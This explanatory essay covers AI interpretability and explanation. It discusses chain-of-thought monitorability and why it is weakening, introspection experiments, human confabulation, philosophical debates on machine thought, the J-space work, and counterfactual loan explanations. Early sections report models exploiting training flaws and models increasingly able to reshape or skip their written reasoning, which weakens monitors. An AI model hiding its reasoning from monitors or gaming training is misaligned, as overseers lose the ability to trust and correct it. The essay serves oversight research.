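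Reinforcement learning often scores only the final answer. This usually makes networks hard to read, but it benefits the chain of thought, because nothing directly rewards the model for making its written reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers scored the reasoning too, it might look better but reflect the model's decisions less well. They don't rule out scoring it, because training a model to reason in safer ways could be worth some loss of faithfulness.

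Chains of thought have been useful in practice despite their omissions. When models exploited flaws in their training, their chains of thought often described it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A suspicious passage is a good reason to investigate, but an innocent-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, particularly when the task was easy enough to do without one.

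### Hard problems with no visible working

Fewer and fewer tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people oversee models were weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

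AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working, and expressed the difficulty as the estimated time a strong competition mathematics student would need. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested had managed problems of at most about six minutes.

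Even if one model's chain of thought was good evidence of how it solved a problem, its successor's may be weak evidence on the same problem. The steps missing from the chain of thought are in the activations, which the developer can record but can't yet reliably interpret.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity after pre-training reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve its reasoning without a chain of thought.

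A link with perplexity makes sense because, in ordinary pre-training, a model has to predict the next token of someone else's text without writing out any reasoning first, so it must do any work the prediction needs internally. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and wants all leading developers to publish both measurements. Models that predict better also tend to differ in size and training data, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of these matters most. The distinction hardly matters to anyone who relies on reading the text, since developers are trying to improve all three.

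The argument about layers explains the effect of architecture. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. If the 60-layer model ran through its layers three times per token, it could do 180 steps before it had to write anything, and the 1,000-step task would have to pass through the text only five times.

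A model's chain of thought is weaker evidence of its reasoning if the model can easily change what it writes there when told to, an ability OpenAI calls controllability. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI called models' surprisingly low controllability scores good news. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports newer results. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its own reasoning text 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability.

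These tests show what models can do when instructed, but AISI has no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. According to 凤凰网, models still have difficulty maintaining such control when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

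### Whether models can detect changes to their own states

The addition example raises the question of whether a model has any access to its own internal states, or only repeats what people say about theirs. This is hard to test by asking about ordinary thoughts, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore insert a known pattern into the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices.

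*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude models could notice a thought injected into their activations. The researchers derived a steering direction for "all caps" from a prompt written in capital letters and a control prompt. They told the model that they might inject a thought, then added the direction to its activations in some trials but not others. In one injection trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something and identified it as related to capitals.

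Claude reported an injection before its text showed any sign of one, so it must have used something in its activations. If it had already started writing in capitals, it could have read its own text and guessed what the researchers had done. Anthropic reported that Claude detected injections only about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and that false alarms were very rare.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures introspective awareness with two rates. The detection rate is the share of injections that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of trials without an injection in which it reports one anyway. A model shows introspective awareness only if its detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate, because a model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection. The researchers tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google.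 Even with the layer and injection strength that worked best, the detection rate was at least 32% for only 242 of the concepts.

A model may also detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. By default the model denied that anything had happened, reporting just 0.3% of injections. When the researchers included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The middle layers contained clear signs of detection that the final layers weakened, much as the chess network sometimes found the right move in a middle layer and then lost it.

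The model could also identify the concept to some extent. Perfectly identifying one of nine equally likely concepts would provide log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information. The model's answers provided 0.61 bits by default and 1.05 bits with the extra document, which is well above chance but far from reliable. It is a little worrying that a document about what AI systems can do changes a model's reports about itself so much, though the low false-alarm rate shows that the model wasn't just agreeing with the document.

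Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high if the event is rare. Suppose one conversation in 100 contains an injection, and a model detects 40% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 conversations it would report 40 real injections and raise 99 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its reports would be right.

These experiments are good evidence that some reports depend on the model's internal state in the right way. But detecting a foreign concept is much simpler than explaining how one reached an answer, and none of the results suggest that Claude could have described the two paths it uses to add 36 and 59.

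### How well people explain their own choices

People also give confident but false explanations of their own behaviour, which psychologists call confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*.

In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the stockings' position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position might have affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it.

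Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles the hint tests. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When participants were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third said the hint had helped them. That is close to the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much.

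Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often can't observe the causes of their choices, so they infer a likely cause from what they know about people in general. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this explanation well, because it is what someone would guess if they knew how people add but couldn't see how Claude had reached its answer.

In a later experiment, described in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. Each person made 15 choices. After three of them, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it.

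People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. The figure was no more than 26% even counting those who said later that they had suspected something. In the rest, people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One person praised the woman's earrings, though the woman they had actually chosen wore none. The researchers compared these explanations with those for real choices and found no significant difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were, so reading the explanations would not have revealed which ones were false.

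These studies are consistent with people knowing something about their own thinking. In the stockings study, shoppers may have looked from left to right and really found the last pair better. They would then have reported their impression accurately and missed only its cause. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, whereas asking them later why they did something invites guesswork. A model's chain of thought is like thinking aloud, and its later explanation is like answering afterwards, but a model, unlike a person, can be designed so that it must use what it writes.

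Honest people give false explanations of their own behaviour too, so a model's false explanation of its behaviour is not in itself evidence of deceit or of a defect found only in machines.

It doesn't make the model's explanation any more reliable. People who have to rely on each other's accounts usually know something about the speaker, and they share enough experience to make a fair guess at what would influence them. Those guesses may fail for a system that adds by estimating the total and looking up the last digit. One model may also answer millions of users, so a single mistaken pattern of explanation can be repeated far more widely than one person's. (Whether the law should ask more of machines than of people is a separate question.)

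A model's account of its reasoning is also much easier to check than a person's. Johansson and colleagues needed sleight of hand to learn whether people knew what they had chosen, and they couldn't erase anyone's memory and try the same choice again. A researcher with access to a model can run the same question a thousand times in fresh conversations, change one word, and count how often the answer changes. If the model's explanation is that a certain fact decided its answer, the researcher can test this directly by removing that fact.

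## Whether such systems think

Someone who asks whether a chatbot thinks may be asking about its behaviour, its reasoning, its beliefs and goals, or its experience. A system behaves intelligently if it does things that would take intelligence in a person. It reasons if it reaches an answer by manipulating internal states that stand for things such as spiders or France. It has beliefs and goals if some of its states represent how things are and others represent what it is trying to bring about. It thinks consciously if being that system feels like something. A chess program that finds a brilliant sacrifice has behaved intelligently, but the move alone doesn't show that the program reasoned, wanted to win or felt anything.

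### Turing's game and Block's table

Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the game in 2025, and interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen had told the model to play a particular sort of person. Without that instruction, it fooled interrogators well under half the time.

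Turing expected people to object that a machine could win without having any thoughts. He replied that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either, so people follow the polite convention that everyone thinks. He also accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason, so he treated winning as good evidence of thought but did not treat losing as evidence against it.

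Ned Block argued in 1981 that winning the imitation game isn't enough to show that a system thinks. He described a machine that stores a sensible reply, written in advance by people, for every possible conversation up to some length. It looks up the conversation so far and outputs the stored reply. It would do as well in the game as the people who wrote its entries, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. If he is right, two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs can differ in whether they think, because they produce those outputs differently.

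Nobody could build Block's machine, since even a table for short inputs would need far more rows than the observable universe has atoms. His argument needs the machine only to be conceivable, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence is nothing more than behaviour. But the machine's impossible size does support Turing's case in practice. A real system that can hold long, varied conversations can't be looking up whole conversations, so its behaviour is good evidence that it isn't Block's machine. Behaviour is much weaker evidence about what the system does instead, so researchers have to look inside to find out, as they did with the network that added using waves.

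### The Chinese room

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. He imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the shapes and pass other symbols back. To the people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

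The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain can understand Chinese although none of its neurons does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. His critics said that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one's failure to understand Chinese would not show that the other failed too. Others suggested connecting the room to cameras and robot arms, so that its symbols were linked to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

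The systems reply seems right that we can infer little about the room from the man's ignorance. But it doesn't show that the room understands anything, which would require an account of what gives an internal state its meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe representations as internal components whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. They separate the vehicle, such as a direction in a network's activations, from its content, such as spiders. Researchers can test whether a pattern represents spiders by checking whether it is present when spiders matter to the task, and whether replacing it changes the behaviour as a change of subject would.

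Searle would say that such a test only shows symbols causing other symbols. No experiment on a network could answer his objection, because he meant it to cover every program, whatever it does inside. His argument therefore doesn't distinguish Block's table from a network that works its answers out, though that difference matters for whether a system reasons.

### Why opacity settles nothing

People's inability to follow what a system does doesn't show that it isn't thinking. Nobody can follow what the neurons in a friend's brain are doing either, and the friend still thinks. If a system counted as thinking only when people could follow it, thinking would depend on the observer. The weights of the modular-addition network stayed the same while researchers worked out how it added, so if it wasn't thinking before they understood it, it can't have started when they did.

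A process can be too strange for people to follow without being thought. Thompson's evolved circuit baffled engineers, but it only told one tone from another. Turing defied anyone to predict the replies of his small program for the Manchester computer, but he never suggested that it was thinking.

A full explanation of a process does not show that the process isn't thinking. If it did, a complete neuroscience would show that people don't think. People are nonetheless tempted to make this inference. Turing observed in a 1948 report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind, and that we are less inclined to do so once we can explain and predict its behaviour.

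### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a sceptical paper called *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave increasingly hard puzzles to models trained to write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023.

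The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete Tower of Hanoi puzzles of 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle of 11, which suggests that its success depended on how often similar puzzles had appeared in its training data.

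Critics soon found problems with the tests. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models were bound to fail, and that the long Tower of Hanoi answers ran into limits on output length. His reply had begun as a joke with Claude listed as an author, and he later said that it contained mistakes. A more careful follow-up by researchers in Spain found that models could solve solvable river-crossing puzzles with over 100 pairs of travellers. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, and the output limit didn't fully explain this.

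A system that uses a sound method but makes occasional mistakes should also show a sudden collapse. If each move independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a perfect solution is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and 0.03% for 13. A person working on paper would have similar trouble. But such mistakes don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, so Apple's paper did identify a real weakness in the models of early 2025.

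It is no longer a good guide to what models can do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude found with Levent Alpöge, which the Lean community checked and certified in November 2026, runs to millions of lines. Whatever such a system is doing, it can produce very long chains of correct inference. But as with the puzzles, the result is little evidence of how the system reached it.

### How the Jacobian lens works

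*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence so far about reasoning inside a language model. The Anthropic researchers looked for internal patterns that a model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so at the time. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Here, the slopes show how much each activation in the final layer would change if an activation in an earlier layer changed slightly. The final layer determines the score of every token in the vocabulary, so the slopes also show which words a small change would make more likely.

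In a single text, a pattern might make a word more likely for some reason peculiar to that text. The researchers therefore averaged the slopes over 1,000 texts, counting effects on later tokens as well as the current one:

J = average of (change in final-layer activations at this or a later token ÷ small change in activations at the layer under study)

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the list of activations being read, norm rescales the result, and W is the model's table for turning final activations into word scores. Suppose adding a little of some pattern raises the score for "spider" at a rate of 3 in one text and 1 in another, but lowers it at a rate of 1 in a third. The average rate is 1. A pattern that raises the score in nearly every text will have a higher average than one whose effects mostly cancel out.

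This gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The researchers read it as a ranked list of words, and the list makes sense only from about a third of the way through the model. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the word the model is about to output.

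Even in the middle layers, a word on the list isn't always a hidden thought. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest slopes are either between a token and the output at almost the same position or at a few particular positions in the text. A word can therefore appear because the model will soon say it or because a concept has effects much later in the text. The paper proposes filters to separate the two cases.

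### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model was using it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else alone. In a layer with three activations, if "spider" were the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" were (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) into (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). Real directions overlap, so the researchers first have to calculate how much of each is present. After the swap, the model answered "6".

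On 50 questions that also needed an unstated intermediate step, the same swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", so that swapping the concepts changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

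Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different parts of the model use the same representation. They replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in several prompts, and the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that the model also gave the yuan as the currency. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit shouldn't have changed all four answers.

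The swap worked best for countries. Over 192 trials that also included months, animals and number words, it worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and it did worst with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for number words.

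### What the model can do without the J-space

Some tasks ignore the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
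| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The model kept writing in Spanish, so it must also have represented the language somewhere outside the J-space. It used the J-space when it had to name the language or do something new with that information.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them over the widest range reduced accuracy on the two-step questions nearly to zero. The model still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of texts, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. It became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. On school mathematics problems, it lost much less accuracy when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer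 at once. This fits the earlier argument that written text can carry intermediate results when the layers can't.

These experiments are good evidence that Claude sometimes reasons, in the sense of using internal representations to reach a conclusion. The swaps changed its answers as a different thought would have changed a person's. They are better evidence than an accurate probe would be. But the chains of reasoning are short, and the swaps failed in a large minority of cases.

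Neel Nanda and two junior researchers tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. His report is in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three commentaries that Anthropic invited. They reproduced several results, including those for questions in other languages, but not those for arithmetic and poetry. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so this test didn't show that Qwen had used the concept to get the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the model links pairs such as France and Paris directly. He is still convinced, mainly by the experiments on Claude, that models have a working memory for intermediate results.

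Nanda's group also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in Qwen's activations when it processed ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally pointed out the pun. When the group steered it away from those tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Nanda calls this preliminary, and the group chose its examples by hand, but the result hints that the J-space may contain questions as well as answers.

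### Whether the J-space is a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared store that broadcasts it to all these systems.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say a conscious machine would need to make selected information available throughout the system and monitor itself. They see clear signs in Claude that information is widely available and preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They find it especially interesting that nobody designed the J-space, because this suggests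 brains and networks may arrive at the same solution to the problem of flexible thought.

They also proposed tests, some of which Anthropic then ran. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. To look for a similar effect in the model, the researchers blended the input numbers for two country names in different proportions. Activations in the early layers changed smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they settled close to one country or the other. Another test used lists that ended in "river" whenever they began with "violin". In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at supplying the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. People similarly seem to need conscious access to link events separated by a delay.

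Transformers such as Claude differ greatly from the brain. Brain activity circulates in loops, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Its J-space seems to hold more than human working memory, with about 25 active words compared with three or four items, but many of the words overlap and may amount to about six distinct ideas.

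In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, the blogger izaktait argues that the lack of loops rules out a workspace, because information never returns to the layers it came from. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many steps as it has layers, and that a model can continue for longer by writing tokens and reading them back. The objection matters for the comparison with brains but has little bearing on whether the model reasons, since a process can go through several steps without running in a loop.

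In another commentary from Anthropic's set, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some of Claude's representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but they aren't yet convinced that these form a unified system. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing, for example, might become available by separate mechanisms and have little effect on each other. The lens would still group them together, because it picks out anything that tends to influence future words.

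The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a harsher criticism in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective). He argues that global workspace theory, stripped to its minimum, describes only the ability to report, which makes it trivial as a scientific theory. AXR Lab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* quotes his complaint that the researchers dropped most of the requirements for a workspace and kept those that naturally accompany reportability.

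This is a fair objection to treating the J-space as a sign of consciousness, but it doesn't make the experiments trivial. The lens selects the "spider" direction for its effect on the word "spider". That definition doesn't imply that replacing it with the "ant" direction will make the model output "6".

The J-space may well be a by-product of training a network to output words, but that wouldn't show that the model doesn't reason with it. The ability to add is also a by-product of training on text, and language models really do add. Nanda gives a plausible account of how training could produce the J-space. A model that solves problems in several steps has to store intermediate results, and many parts of the network can use them more easily if they share a format. Since the model must eventually output words, directions related to words are a natural choice.

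### Beliefs and goals

Daniel Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. To do this, which he called taking the intentional stance, you work out what the system ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. He gave the example of a programmer who said that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the program contained this rule, but the remark described a real pattern in its play.

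The test seems too easy, since even a thermostat passes it to a small degree. Dennett replied that the intentional stance adds almost nothing for a thermostat, which is easy to predict from its design, but is indispensable for a person or a good chess program. Block's table is a harder case for him because the stance would predict its conversation perfectly, although the machine only looks up lines.

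Predicting a system's behavior from assumed beliefs and goals can fail in ways that only its internals explain, even when the method usually works. In thousands of puzzles, the chess network in Sandmann and colleagues' study found the winning move in a middle layer but then chose another. Anyone who assumed that the network wanted to win and knew the winning move would have wrongly expected it to play that move.

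In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to read beliefs and goals from a system's internals. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when the full statement is known, the system might believe it, want it to be true or merely be supposing it. Chalmers would like a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they arise. For a chess system, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then a goal of making that move.

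To decide what a state represents, philosophers look at what brings it about and what it goes on to do. Chalmers finds that existing methods use one or both kinds of evidence, but that all of them fall well short of a thought log:

- Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, as someone with that belief would. But asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower.
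- Probes of a network trained on the board game Othello can read whether a square holds a black or a white piece. When researchers changed that information in the activations, the network's moves suited the changed board. This is good evidence of something like a belief, but each probe covers one proposition, and to train it researchers must already know when that proposition is true.
- Sparse autoencoders find concepts but don't show how the concepts combine into statements.
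- A chain of thought already consists of statements, but it may be incomplete or unfaithful.

The J-lens came later and has the same difficulty as sparse autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. One of their experiments comes closer to showing an intention. They told the model that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. The J-space contained words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. When they swapped these words between the two cases, the model's choice reversed in both.

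Some philosophers object that only a mind can have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and aim for 70. Such attitudes are useful for predicting what a system will do, but defining them this way also makes the claim that an AI system has goals much less remarkable. The interesting questions are how many such states the system has, how well they fit together, and how much of its behaviour they explain. For large language models, the evidence supports belief-like and goal-like states in particular tasks, but nobody can yet produce a list of them that is close to complete.

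### Why consciousness is a further question

Block later distinguished two meanings of consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as the way pain feels. The J-space experiments are about access consciousness, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* and Anthropic both say that they don't establish whether Claude has subjective experience.

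Claude's descriptions of its experience don't settle whether it thinks. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of Claude's J-space, the descriptions stayed fluent but became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described the feelings of an imaginary person opening a letter. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general, which a system could do whether or not it had experiences.

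Dehaene and Naccache believe the apparent gap between access and experience will disappear once scientists understand access well enough. If they are right, research like this could eventually answer the question. Butlin and his co-authors raise their estimate of the chance that such models have experiences only modestly. Theories like the global workspace were built to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so they may leave out conditions that every human brain meets and a computer doesn't, such as being alive. Chalmers expects a log of conscious states to be harder to build than a log of beliefs, because building one would require a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to experience.

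## Explanations owed to people affected by an automated decision

When an automated system refuses someone a loan, the explanation they need depends on what they want to do next. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell gave three reasons a person might want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a better result next time. An applicant who suspects a mistake in their records needs to know which data the bank used, while one who plans to reapply needs to know what to change and by how much.

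### One refusal, four answers

Suppose Ana earns £32,000, owes £10,000 and has been in her job for two years. A bank scores her application with this formula, in thousands of pounds, and lends if the score is at least 32:

score = income − debt + 4 × years in job − 2 × ReLU(debt − income/4)

The last term is an extra penalty that applies only to people who owe more than a quarter of their income. Ana scores 32 − 10 + 8 − 4 = 26, and the bank refuses her. Real credit models can be far larger, but in many of them, as in this one, the effect of one factor depends on another.

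The bank could give Ana the full parameters. This answer would be completely faithful, and the formula is short enough that she could use them to recompute her score and try out changes. If the model were a thousand decision trees, the parameters would be just as faithful but useless to her unless she hired an expert.

A list of influential factors is easier to read. To make one, the bank could replace each of Ana's figures in turn with that of a typical borrower and see how much her score rises. But the result depends on who counts as typical:

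| Comparison | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed (£36,000, £9,000, 2 years) | +6 | +3 | 0 |
| All applicants (£34,000, £6,000, 3 years) | +3 | +8 | +4 |

Income is the main reason in the first comparison and the least important in the second. Both lists are accurate, but a reader who sees only one can't tell which comparison the bank used. Ana also can't tell from a list how much more income would have been enough.

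*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that identifies a minimal change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank that refused Ana a loan could tell her that it would have lent to her if she had owed £8,000. This claim is only about which output the model gives for a particular input, so the bank can check it by running the model again with the new figure, even if nobody understands how the model reaches its decision. The explanation would also help Ana contest the refusal. If she owes only £7,500 and the bank's records are wrong, she would know that the error caused the refusal.

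The bank could instead train a simpler model to imitate the original. Suppose it gets the rule "lend to anyone who earns at least £35,000 or has been in their job for at least four years", which agrees with the original for 90% of applicants. If the bank lends to 85% of applicants, that is only five percentage points better than the rule "lend to everyone". The imitation gives a rough general picture, but it is a poor guide for Ana because it doesn't mention debt, and paying off £2,000 would have been enough to get her the loan.

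### When two counterfactuals point different ways

Ana could have got the loan in several ways, and the advice they imply conflicts:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £4,000 more | 32 | Lend |
| Owe £2,000 less | 32 | Lend |
| Be in the same job for 18 months longer | 32 | Lend |
| Move to a new job that pays £4,000 more | 24 | Refuse |

The first row suggests looking for a better-paid job, and the third suggests staying in her current one. If she takes a new job at £36,000, her years in the job go back to zero and her score falls below the 26 she started with. She would need to earn £42,000 in a new job to get the loan. The bank's statement about income was true, but it assumed that everything else stayed the same. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warned in 2020 that the actions people can take often change several factors at once.

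*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes other ways a loan applicant can read too much into a counterfactual. She may assume that it will still hold when she is two years older, or that exceeding the suggested change can only help. Either assumption can be wrong if the model is complex. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

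Wachter and colleagues proposed choosing the change that is closest to the applicant's actual situation. Their method looks for an input that reaches the desired score and is as near as possible to the original, with each change divided by how much that factor typically varies between applicants. If the typical variation is £8,000 for income, £5,000 for debt and three years for time in a job, the distance is:

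distance = |change in income| / 8 + |change in debt| / 5 + |change in years| / 3

The three successful changes are then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 away, so the bank would tell Ana about her debt. If debts typically varied by only £2,000, the same change would be 1.0 away, and the bank would tell her about one of the other two changes instead. No formula can show which change is easiest for her.

Wachter and colleagues also suggested giving people several counterfactuals, which seems better than letting the lender choose one. A lender free to choose could mention debt but omit that a change of sex or postcode would also have reversed the decision. Wachter and colleagues noted that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the decision didn't depend on it.

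### What European law counts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

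For years scholars disagreed about what this phrase required. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, in the preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes readings ranging from a very limited right to be informed to a full right to explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt were among those who argued that the GDPR contained no right to have individual decisions explained. Others doubted that such a right would achieve much. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that an earlier EU provision on automated decisions had little practical effect.

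The Court of Justice of the European Union settled many questions about these explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

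An expert appointed by the Viennese court said CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

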